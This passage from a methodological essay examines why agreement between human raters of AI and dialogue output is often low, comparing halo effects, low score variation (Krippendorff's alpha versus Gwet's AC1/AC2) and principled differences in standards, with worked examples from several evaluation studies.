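| Different raters, same item | p + pi | .03 | .69 |
| Different raters, different items | p | .02 | .68 |

With ten items, Cronbach's alpha for one rater is .96 in both cases, because it depends only on the first row. The evidence about where the correlation comes from is all in the other two rows.

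Managers' ratings fall between the two columns. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that the general performance factor explains 13.5 percent of the variance in Scullen and colleagues' data, and the individual rater effect explains 58 percent on average. Leaving out the small effects of the rater's role, these figures imply that two dimensions correlate at about .71 when one rater scores both, and at about .14 when a different rater scores each.

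The .14 is above zero, and random error makes it smaller than the true relationship. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, corrected 90 years of published correlations for halo and three other kinds of error. A general factor still explained 60 percent of the variance in performance itself. Halo had inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33 percent in supervisors' ratings and 63 percent in peers' ratings. At those rates, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .67 in supervisors' ratings and .82 in peers' ratings. For job performance, these results support both the objection that the qualities go together and the halo view that raters exaggerate how closely they do.

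The objection is much weaker where agreement is near zero. A response that is good on every item should look good to most competent raters, which would raise agreement along with Cronbach's alpha. The covariance between two raters' total scores is the sum of the covariances between every item on one form and every item on the other, and with ten items, 90 of those 100 pairs join different items. If the totals have a near-zero correlation, the correlations between items on the two forms are therefore also near zero on average. In the exercise study, real quality can account for only a small part of the experts' Cronbach's alphas above .92. The objection could still hold for a panel whose Krippendorff's alpha is low because some raters are stricter than others. Strictness doesn't affect these correlations, so evaluators should run the test on them.

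The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general form of the test in 1959, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of two different traits by the same method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies this rule to personality scores for simulated users. Across 360 tests, scores for the same trait from two methods correlated at .73 on average, and the rule held in 71 percent of cases. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always passed, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are close in meaning, often failed.

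A correlation that persists across raters does not always reflect real quality. If a polished layout impresses everyone, all the raters may give high marks for both accuracy and clarity, and the correlations between raters will be high even though layout has nothing to do with accuracy. The test distinguishes one rater's impression from an impression that raters share, but it doesn't show whether the shared impression is correct.

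Qiu, Hu and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in a small experiment in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). They took three pairs of AI responses that differed in meaning and edited each pair to match in headings, bullet points, emphasis, openings and closings. Eight people rated how similar the two responses were overall. A day later, the same people rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately, from 1 to 5.

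| Pair | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair 1 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Matched pair 2 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 4.13 |
| Matched pair 3 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Ordinary pairs with low similarity (mean) | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.72 |

Matching form may have raised the overall rating by half a point at most, but it did not raise the ratings for meaning, which were lower than those for the ordinary pairs. These raters could keep two criteria apart when the instructions defined them sharply and the pairs called for different ratings on each. However, this evidence comes from only three pairs, and similarity is a more neutral question than quality. A rater who likes a response has a reason to rate it higher on every criterion, which a rater comparing two texts does not have.

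### The conversational-recommender study

In a larger study, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings of dialogues show a halo effect. They asked crowd workers to read and rate conversations in which one person recommends movies to another. Researchers use such ratings to evaluate chatbots, but these conversations were all between humans, so the results are about how outsiders rate a transcript and apply only indirectly to ratings of AI output.

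The researchers sampled 200 dialogues and recruited 124 native English speakers, of whom 117 passed the quality checks. Each worker rated nine of the dialogues and one deliberately bad one, which gave 1,053 usable ratings, or between four and eight per dialogue. Each rating consisted of 18 scores from 1 to 5, one for each dimension of the CRS-Que questionnaire, including accuracy, trust, novelty and rapport. The median worker took about 23 minutes for the whole task, or less than eight seconds per score including the time to read the dialogues, so workers had little opportunity to consider each dimension separately.

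Müller and colleagues give several reliability figures for every dimension. The table shows six of them. The "crossed model" has separate terms for the dialogue and the rater, while the one-way ICC has a term for only the dialogue.

| Dimension | Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha | One rater, crossed model | One rater, one-way ICC | Mean of about five raters, crossed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .28 | .30 | .00 | .69 |
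| Satisfaction | .28 | .30 | .00 | .69 |
| Transparency | .22 | .22 | .22 | .60 |
| Novelty | .22 | .22 | .00 | .59 |
| Rapport | .15 | .15 | .00 | .47 |
| Humanness | .14 | .12 | .00 | .41 |

Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha ranged from .14 to .28 across all 18 dimensions, which is low but clearly above chance. The one-way ICC was zero for every dimension except transparency. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in how strictly raters scored. They say these differences overwhelm the one-way ICC, while the crossed model and ordinal alpha discount them.

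The formulas do not support this account. The crossed-model figure for one rater is the dialogue variance divided by the sum of the dialogue, rater and residual variances, so the denominator already includes differences in strictness between raters. A one-way model counts those differences in the residual variance instead. As long as different raters score different dialogues, the two figures should be about equal whether or not raters differ in strictness. They are equal for transparency. Novelty has the same crossed-model figure and Krippendorff's alpha as transparency, but its one-way ICC is zero.

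The previous section showed that differences in strictness can lower a one-way coefficient when the same few people score everything. That can't have happened here, because any two scores from different dialogues had less than a 1 percent chance of coming from the same worker. Bad luck is also implausible, because the researchers' power analysis found that 200 dialogues with five raters each gave an 80 percent chance of detecting an ICC as low as about .06. Hughes showed that Krippendorff's alpha with the interval distance is the one-way ICC, and switching to the ordinal distance is very unlikely to change .00 to .28 on a five-point scale. The most likely explanation is that the software failed to fit the one-way model for 17 of the 18 dimensions.

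The ordinal version does not adjust for strictness either, because it ranks each score among all raters' scores, and a strict rater's scores rank low. For the two raters in the earlier example, who ranked four responses identically but scored them 2 points apart, Krippendorff's alpha is −.22 with the ordinal distance, lower than with the interval distance. Citations of the recommender study should therefore use the Krippendorff or crossed-model values and describe agreement as weak, not absent.

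Müller and colleagues based their halo claim on correlations between 18 dimensions, calculated after averaging the ratings of each dialogue. Thirteen dimensions fell into three strongly correlated groups: one about satisfaction, trust and the intention to use or buy; one about control and responsiveness; and one about competence. The researchers concluded that these dimensions "collapse into a single global quality signal" because of a pronounced halo effect. Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability fell outside the groups.

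Averaging scores across raters cancels much of each rater's private impression, so averages are poor evidence of such impressions. For accuracy and satisfaction, differences between dialogues accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the averages, and raters and noise accounted for the other 31 percent. Even if that 31 percent were all halo, it could add at most .31 to the correlation between accuracy and satisfaction. Any correlation above that comes from differences between dialogues that several raters noticed, and dialogues with accurate recommendations may simply have been more satisfying.

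The evidence for separate dimensions is also open to doubt. Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy and explainability had the four lowest reliabilities, and noisy scores correlate weakly with everything. If all 18 items measured the same thing with unrelated errors, the averages for accuracy and satisfaction would correlate at .69, but those for humanness and satisfaction at only .53.

The study is good evidence that outsiders' scores for these dialogues contain few distinct dimensions. It is weak evidence that a halo effect is the reason, because Müller and colleagues did not compare correlations within and between raters. They published their ratings, so someone else could make the comparison.

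### Items that ask the same question

High correlations between items can also come from the rubric itself. Suppose three items ask whether a response is clear, easy to follow and well explained. A rater who considers each item separately will still give three similar scores, because the questions are nearly the same. If raters differ in what they find clear, Cronbach's alpha will be high and agreement between raters low, even though no rater's impression on one item affected their score on another.

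*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports correlations between criteria in existing human ratings of machine-written text. The highest was .76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot's conversation was. Avoiding repetition, asking questions and making sense correlated weakly with most other criteria. A strong halo effect should have raised those correlations too, so the overlap in meaning between "interesting" and "enjoyable" better explains the .76.

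A table of correlations often can't show whether raters scored one overall impression (halo) or the items were worded redundantly. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), scores on four teaching criteria correlated highly, and the researchers concluded that the criteria were not distinct "either by definition or by perception", or both. Agreement coefficients calculated separately for each item don't help either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was −.001 for severity and −.014 for likelihood, but we can't tell from these values whether a psychiatrist who scored one high also scored the other high. Comparing correlations within and between raters doesn't separate halo from redundant wording, because a rater's own view of clarity affects their scores on every item about clarity.

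Comparing items that overlap in meaning with items that don't is more useful. Redundant wording makes only the overlapping items correlate, while halo should make all of them correlate, as it apparently did with the ratings of intelligence and physique for Thorndike's cadets. An evaluator who suspects halo can add an item whose scores shouldn't otherwise correlate with the rest and check whether they do.

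The experts in the exercise study had Cronbach's alphas of .92 to .94, which are too high to come from overlap between a few items. If ten items formed five pairs of near-synonyms, with correlations of .90 within each pair and zero between pairs, the average correlation over all 45 combinations would be only .10, and alpha would be .53. An alpha of .92 to .94 requires an average correlation of about .55 to .62. The rubric had some overlapping items, such as completeness and specificity, but it also covered safety, clarity and feasibility, so each expert's scores must have been linked across criteria with different meanings. An expert could produce such scores by copying one impression down the form or by reaching ten similar judgments from one professional standpoint. The scores don't indicate which happened. Experiments that change the order of the items or the design of the rubric provide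 better evidence.

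## The view that agreement looks low because the scores hardly vary

Some statisticians question the halo view's assumption that the raters disagree. Krippendorff's alpha compares how far apart raters' scores are on the same response with the spread of all the scores, so it can be near zero even when raters almost always match, if nearly every response gets the same score.

### The prevalence paradox

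Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Both call 94 of them safe. Of the other six, Rater A alone flags three as unsafe and Rater B alone flags the other three. They agree on 94 percent of the responses, so the observed disagreement is .06. The pool of 200 labels contains 194 "safe" and 6 "unsafe", and two labels drawn from it differ with a probability of 2 × 194 × 6 / (200 × 199), or .0585. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − .06/.0585, or −.03. If each rater had flagged half of the responses and they had still agreed on 94 percent, alpha would have been .88.

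Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 for Cohen's kappa, and it became known as the prevalence paradox because it depends on how common each label is. They also described a second paradox, in which raters who differ in how often they use a label can get a higher coefficient than raters who use it about equally often. The statistician Kilem Gwet argues in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015) that both affect Krippendorff's alpha too. For example, if two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses, alpha is .13 when one flags 60 and the other 70, but .20 when one flags 60 and the other 30. Such complaints have multiplied since 2013, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024).

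Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, works out how the first paradox arises. Suppose each rater labels 97 percent of the safe responses and 97 percent of the unsafe ones correctly, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 94 percent of responses, whatever the mix. Gwet's formulas give these values for a large set:

| Unsafe responses in the set | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
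|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | .88 |
| 5% | 94% | .59 |
| 1% | 94% | .23 |
| None | 94% | .00 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. Only the responses differ.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet's remedy is to change what counts as chance agreement. For Krippendorff's alpha, chance is what would happen if someone shuffled all the labels among the responses. Gwet assumes instead that raters usually know the right label and guess only on some responses, so that two raters can agree by chance only where at least one of them guesses. With two labels, the calculation has three steps:

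1. A rater who guesses picks either label with equal probability. If at least one rater guesses, the two therefore agree half of the time.
2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the spread of the labels. If p is the share of "unsafe" among all labels, the estimate is 4p(1 − p). It is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. In the example, p is .03 and the estimate is .116.
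3. Chance agreement is the product of the two, 2p(1 − p), which is .058 here.

The coefficient is then:

AC1 = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 100 responses, AC1 is (.94 − .058) / (1 − .058), or .94. It stays between .88 and .94 in the four rows of the table above.

AC1 counts only exact matches. AC2 extends it to rating scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of scores gets a weight, and the usual quadratic weight is 1 minus the squared difference divided by the squared length of the scale. From 1 to 5, scores one point apart get 1 − 1/16, or .94, and scores four points apart get 0. The average weight of the raters' paired scores replaces raw agreement. Chance agreement becomes:

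(sum of all weights / (q × (q − 1))) × sum of p(1 − p) over the scale points

Here q is the number of scale points and p is the share of scores at each one. For a five-point scale with quadratic weights, the first factor is 18.75/20, or .94.

The weak point is the second step, which treats lopsided labels as a sign that raters seldom guess, because guesses can be lopsided too. Two people who each flag 3 percent of responses at random, without reading them, will agree on about 94 percent of responses and have an AC1 of .94. On a five-point scale, two people who toss a coin to choose between a 4 and a 5 for each response have a weighted agreement of .97 and a chance agreement of .47, so their AC2 is also .94. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0 in both cases. Gwet shows that AC1 comes closer than competing coefficients to the true level of agreement when one label is rare, but his model assumes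 that every label not given at random is correct.

### Krippendorff's reply

Krippendorff defended alpha in a response to Zhao, Liu and Deng, who had listed 13 paradoxes in *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*. Gwet (2013) quotes the response at length in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*. Suppose two doctors test 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but in different people, so they agree on 998 results and Krippendorff's alpha is just below zero. Krippendorff considered that value correct because the doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease, and he called such a test "totally unreliable".

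Gwet objected that a coefficient of agreement has to be high when raters match 998 times, and that the quality of the test is a separate question. He also reversed the example, so that the disease is very common and each doctor finds only one healthy person, a different one from the other doctor's. The coefficient is again about zero, even though 998 sick people got the right diagnosis. But Gwet has to assume that those 998 diagnoses are right, because a test that came out positive for almost everyone, sick or healthy, would produce the same results.

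Part of this dispute is about the word "reliability". *Do not force agreement* (2016), another reply to Krippendorff, takes reliability coefficients to indicate agreement between coders and notes that he once treated "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* makes a more substantive charge, that the popular coefficients assume raters guess on purpose and as much as possible, when real raters guess reluctantly. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't depend on that assumption. Its expected disagreement is what shuffling the scores would produce, which can serve as a baseline even if nobody guessed.

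The skilled raters in the table show that each side is partly right. When 1 percent of the responses are unsafe, each rater is still correct 97 percent of the time, so a Krippendorff's alpha of .23 is not evidence of carelessness or a bad rubric. But in 1,000 such responses, each rater flags about 10 unsafe ones and about 30 safe ones. Three in four flags are wrong, so the low alpha is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use them. Gwet's argument is a good reason not to blame the raters, but Krippendorff's matters more to an evaluator who needs the scores to tell responses apart.

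An alpha near zero is ambiguous because, according to Krippendorff, it can occur either when observers cannot distinguish the units or when they assign values at random. With so few unsafe labels, a single response can also change the estimate substantially. If both raters had flagged one of the 94 responses they called safe, and had disagreed on the same six, raw agreement would still be 94 percent, but alpha would be .22 instead of −.03.

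### Labels for human-like behavior

AI evaluators often cite the lack of variation to explain low agreement, and readers can sometimes check this explanation against the published numbers. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) studies how often chatbots talk as if they were human. For the study, 37 professional raters marked 13 behaviors as present or absent in a sample of 924 chatbot messages, with three raters per message. The table shows three of the behaviors. Its last three columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming the raw agreement is an average over pairs of raters.

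| Behavior | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Labels that are "present" | AC1 | Chance that a second rater confirms "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 95.6% | .101 | 2.5% | .95 | 12% |
| Personal history | 87.5% | .616 | 21% | .81 | 70% |
| Empathy | 55.6% | .111 | about 50% | .11 | about 56% |

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most behaviors were absent much more often than present, which can lower Krippendorff's alpha despite high raw agreement. This explanation fits references to a friendship or romance with the user, which were rare even though the researchers had added extra examples of the rarer behaviors. Still, when one rater saw such a reference, a second rater saw it only about one time in eight, and AC1 does not show this.

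This explanation does not work for empathy, which raters marked present about half of the time. The labels varied about as much as they could, and the raters still disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for empathy is almost the same as for relationship references, but for a different reason.

### Scores for fact-checking justifications

In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026), two annotators scored AI output for 50 German fact-checks. Three language models had extracted evidence from each article and written a justification of the verdict. The annotators scored the evidence and the justifications for correctness, coherence and completeness, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

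Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −.043 for the coherence of the justifications to .419 for their correctness, with a mean of .157. AC2 ranged from .653 to .877. The two annotators' scores differed by .84 points on average. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues conclude that the low alphas reflect a narrow range of scores more than substantive disagreement.

The small gaps between annotators' scores for the coherence of the justifications support this view. The annotators differed by only .46 points on average and were within one point of each other on 92 percent of the claims. The near-zero Krippendorff's alpha means that scores for different claims were about as close together as two scores for the same claim. The AC2 of .822 adds little evidence, because scores drawn at random from the same pool would have produced almost the same value.

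Completeness is harder to explain this way. The annotators' scores differed by an average of 1.3 points for both tasks, and for the evidence they were within one point of each other on only 46 percent of the claims.

The researchers also averaged each annotator's scores over the three models before calculating agreement. Averaging hides disagreements that cancel out, so the gaps between annotators on single outputs must have been at least as large on average. It also removes the differences between the models, which the annotators probably agreed on, since they consistently scored Gemini highest.

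### Choices between honest and manipulative responses

The ratings were much less skewed in *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated three responses to each of 130 questions: an ordinary one, one from a model instructed to manipulate the user, and one from a model given the same instructions while the researchers steered its internal activations toward honesty. Three annotators per question picked the most and least manipulative responses. Krippendorff's alpha was between −.06 and .04 for single choices. For the full ranking it was .20, or .23 after the researchers dropped four ambiguous kinds of manipulation.

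Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the near-zero values largely to skew, since annotators found the provoked response more manipulative than the ordinary one in 72 percent of the ratings. But raw agreement was also low, since pairs of annotators made the same choice only 59 percent of the time, when 60 percent would be expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha can be high even with a 72 to 28 split. It would have been .80 if annotators had matched 92 percent of the time.

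The design of the comparison better explains the zeros. The researchers meant the provoked response to be the more manipulative one in every question, so the intended answer never changed. If annotators usually chose that answer and made only random errors, Krippendorff's alpha for the comparison would be near zero, however rare the errors were. The ranking is more informative because its three responses were designed to differ, and its alpha of .23 shows that the annotators could only weakly tell them apart.

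### Expert scores within and across models

*Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of adding variation to an evaluation. Nine surgeons and physical therapists scored three models' answers to 20 common questions about scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT Thinking 5.4 | DeepSeek v3.2 | All three |
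|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.53 | 4.84 | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| Scores at the maximum | 65.6% | 21.7% | 18.9% | 35.4% |
| Exact agreement | 50.8% | 34.4% | 37.9% | not given |
| Agreement within one point | 86.2% | 79.6% | 83.8% | not given |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .028 | .015 | −.010 | .109 |

The experts hardly agreed on which of a model's answers were better. When Wang and colleagues pooled the models, Krippendorff's alpha rose to .109, because most of the experts preferred Claude's answers. The differences between the models' mean scores make up about 13 percent of the total variance, which is enough to explain the whole increase.

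Claude's many top scores explain its higher exact agreement, since shuffling its scores would still produce matches about half the time. Top scores don't explain the low Krippendorff's alphas, because DeepSeek had the fewest top scores and the lowest alpha. Individual scores for ChatGPT and DeepSeek had standard deviations above .8 points, but the part of the score that the experts had in common hardly varied.

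The spread of scores averaged over raters can easily mislead. Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026), in *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, asked ten rheumatologists to rate four models' answers to 54 questions about pregnancy and rheumatic disease. Fleiss' kappa was between −.043 and .059. It was lowest for DeepSeek, whose average scores varied least from answer to answer. This narrow range may have caused the low kappa, but it could equally be the result of disagreement, which pulls averages toward the middle. Vossen and colleagues take the narrow spread of DeepSeek's averages as a sign of strong agreement, which its Fleiss' kappas contradict.

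### What a high Cronbach's alpha rules out

Lack of variation can't fully explain low agreement when each rater has a high Cronbach's alpha. If a rater gave every response the same scores, the total scores would have no variance and Cronbach's alpha would be undefined. A value above .90 means that the rater's scores on the different items rose and fell together from one response to the next.

Cronbach's alpha doesn't measure how far a rater's scores move. It is built from a ratio of variances, so shrinking all of a rater's distances from the mean to a tenth leaves it unchanged. Suppose two raters each toss a coin to choose between a 4 and a 5 for each response, then enter the result on all ten items of a rubric. Each rater has a Cronbach's alpha of 1.00, Krippendorff's alpha between them is about 0, and their scores are half a point apart on average. Raters who think every response is good,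 and differ only over whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, can therefore produce high internal consistency and a near-zero Krippendorff's alpha.

The experts who scored the exercise plans varied their scores more than that. Expert 2's averages for the diabetes and knee plans were about 1.4 points apart, a large difference on a five-point scale.

### Adding responses of known quality

Evaluators can test this explanation by adding responses known to be good or bad. They might insert a dangerous error into some accurate answers, then mix the edited answers with the rest so that raters can't identify them by position. If Krippendorff's alpha was low only because the original responses differed too little in quality, it should rise sharply.

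Suppose the evaluator adds 20 plainly unsafe responses to the 100 in the first example, and both raters flag all 20. Krippendorff's alpha rises from −.03 to .84, whereas it would stay near zero if the raters flagged all the responses at random. The increase shows that the raters can recognize gross failures, but alpha for the original 100 responses is still −.03. Because an evaluator can raise alpha just by adding worse responses, the added responses should contain the kinds of failure that the evaluation is meant to catch.

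On a rating scale, the increase depends on how much worse the added responses are than the others, relative to the scatter in the raters' scores. ChatGPT's scoliosis answers had a standard deviation of .86, with almost no shared variance. If the evaluator added an equal number of worse answers and the experts' scores scattered just as much, Krippendorff's alpha would be about:

| Added answers are worse by | Krippendorff's alpha |
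|---|---|
| 1 point | .25 |
| 2 points | .57 |
| 3 points | .75 |

The added answers would have to be about 2.4 points worse on a five-point scale for this panel to reach Krippendorff's lower cut-off of .667. The similarity of ChatGPT's answers therefore only partly explains the low agreement, because the experts also gave the same answer widely different scores.

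## The view that raters apply different standards

Experts who give the same answer widely different scores may each have good reasons. On this view, each rater applies a coherent standard, but the standards differ, so low agreement reflects differences in what the raters value or how they practice their profession. An apparent halo effect, in which a rater scores an answer similarly on every criterion, then reflects the rater's considered position.

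In the following example, Rater A cares most about caution and Rater B about warmth. Each lets that priority decide the score on all ten items of a rubric.

| Response | Cautious? | Warm? | Rater A, every item | Rater B, every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | No | No | 1 | 1 |

Each rater's Cronbach's alpha is 1.00. Krippendorff's alpha is .13 for these four responses, and it approaches 0 as the pattern repeats over more responses. Yet anyone who knew the two priorities could predict every score. Arbitrary first impressions could produce the same coefficients, but the scores would then be impossible to predict from what the responses contain.

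A coherent standard doesn't have to produce a high Cronbach's alpha, though. A rater who values both caution and warmth, and scores them separately, would give Response 2 a 5 for safety and a 1 for empathy. Scores like these lower Cronbach's alpha. A high Cronbach's alpha is therefore compatible with this view but is not evidence for it.

### Perspectivism

Researchers who build datasets for machine learning usually merge several annotators' labels into one, often by majority vote, and treat the result as correct. Perspectivism is the view that they should treat disagreement as data instead.

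Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked crowd workers and medical experts which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence described patients who showed signs of a disease after receiving a contrast agent. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings were reasonable. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that "disagreement is not noise but signal", because it showed which sentences were vague. They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, since annotators had to make choices they might not have thought valid.

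This evidence mostly concerns ambiguous sentences and offers less support for raters with unusual standards. Aroyo and Welty label a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They would therefore screen out an expert who had a coherent view of what makes a good response that no other worker shared.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold, and she reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. She also challenges agreement coefficients because the usual definition of reliability assumes that labels follow a given standard, and she asks which standard that is.

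*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this view. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each case but still combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train and evaluate a model. The argument extends to medicine, where people expect correct answers. In one radiology study the paper cites, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no expert matched the majority in more than 89 percent of cases.

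Perspectivists accept that some disagreement is not principled. Cabitza and colleagues list halo effects, overconfidence and chance variation among its causes. In a longer version of the article, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) add task difficulty and cite a kappa of only .25 for pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides. Pathologists who disagree about a slide probably don't have different values, so low agreement alone cannot show that raters have different values. Neither Plank nor Cabitza and colleagues settle how to separate legitimate variation from error.

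Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and call treating human disagreement as technical noise a "positivistic fallacy." *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes resolvable disagreement, which better instructions or response formats could reduce, from irreducible disagreement, which comes from who the annotators are. The most detailed case for irreducible disagreement in ratings of AI responses comes from a study of three psychiatrists.

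### The psychiatrist study

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which invented users described mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 responses.

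Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they reviewed the scales, scored practice responses and discussed their differences. They then scored every response on eight items from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Afterward, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

The table shows the one-rater ICC in its absolute-agreement form, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's mean score.

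| Item | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | −.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | −.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | −.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .204 | .067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | .204 | −.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | .256 | .062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
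| Actionability | .274 | .131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | .295 | .209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the mean of all three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of only .223 to .556. Scores were on average .60 points from the mean of the three raters for responses about suicidal thoughts, compared with .46 points for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk. But the difference is only .14 points, and it could also arise if responses about suicidal thoughts are harder to judge.

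On the boundaries item, raters scored how clearly a response communicated the model's limits and advised professional help when necessary. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92 percent, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interviews, C explained that a high score required the model to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. C was surprised that so few responses did this. A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

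Jafari and colleagues identified a different clinical approach behind each psychiatrist's scores:

- Rater A put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. Responses that avoided active harm generally passed.
- Rater B asked whether a response would encourage the user to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure.
- Rater C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a model often cannot know.

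They conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that neither averaging nor more annotators would resolve it.

### Indirect signs of internal consistency

Jafari and colleagues show low agreement between raters, but they do not report Cronbach's alpha, so their study gives only indirect evidence of high internal consistency. The clearest evidence is a correlation of .914 between severity and likelihood of harm. If the two items had equal variances, Cronbach's alpha for that pair would be .96.

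Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists judged risk as a whole rather than by its components. The rubric also contributed to the correlation, since a response with no harmful content deserved a 5 on both items. Most scores on these items were high, so many responses probably had no harmful content.

The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores also differed widely by rater, at .901 for Rater B, .397 for Rater A and .051 for Rater C. C's value is low partly because C's boundaries score hardly ever changed. B apparently gave one judgment on two quite different items, while A's scores show no sign of this. Determining whether each psychiatrist's Cronbach's alpha was high would require the full set of item scores.

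### What the negative Krippendorff's alpha means

Jafari and colleagues interpret the −.203 for boundaries as structured disagreement, in which one rater scored high when others scored low. They cite as evidence that rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that rater A scored as 4. But C gave a 2 to 92 percent of all responses, so we would expect about 157 such pairs even if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

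The ICC for the same item is evidence against opposite rankings. It is .087, with a 95 percent interval of .051 to .123, entirely above zero. This version of the ICC can be positive only if the raters' scores rise and fall together on average. The psychiatrists therefore tended slightly to prefer the same responses.

Differences in strictness are enough to explain the negative alpha. With three raters and the interval distance, alpha is negative when the variance of the raters' means is more than three times the variance the raters share. The three means for boundaries have a variance of .82. The shared variance is 8.7 percent of the total, which could not have been much above 2.5, given the raters' means and the scores A and C used. Three times the shared variance is therefore at most about .65, which is less than .82.

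Comparing empathy with correctness also supports the view that raters apply different standards. Both items have an ICC of .204, but Krippendorff's alpha is −.024 for empathy and .067 for correctness. The highest and lowest rater means are 1.24 points apart for empathy and .50 for correctness.

A constant gap between raters can still reflect different standards. If C requires an explicit disclaimer and A doesn't, C will score almost every response lower than A, as happened here. The psychiatrists then disagree about how much a response must do to earn a 4, but they may still agree about which responses do more. Calling this "worse than chance" makes their views sound more opposed than the scores show.

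Differences in strictness explain the other items less well. For active listening, the three raters' means lie within .40 points, yet the one-rater ICC is only .295. Most of the remaining variance must come from raters who disagreed about particular responses or scored them inconsistently. The different-standards view depends on disagreement, but the ratings can't rule out inconsistent scoring because each psychiatrist scored each response only once.

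### How much the interviews can explain

The interviews are the study's main evidence that the disagreement is principled. They fit the boundaries scores well but are harder to reconcile with the scores on the two harm items. Rater C gave the highest scores on both. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", and a 5 for likelihood means that the response has no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action. By these definitions, C considered the responses the safest, although Jafari and colleagues interpret C's scores as showing the most potential for harm. Rater B, whose priority was engagement, saw the most potential for harm, and the safety-first Rater A was in the middle, which is not the order one would expect from the three raters' clinical approaches.

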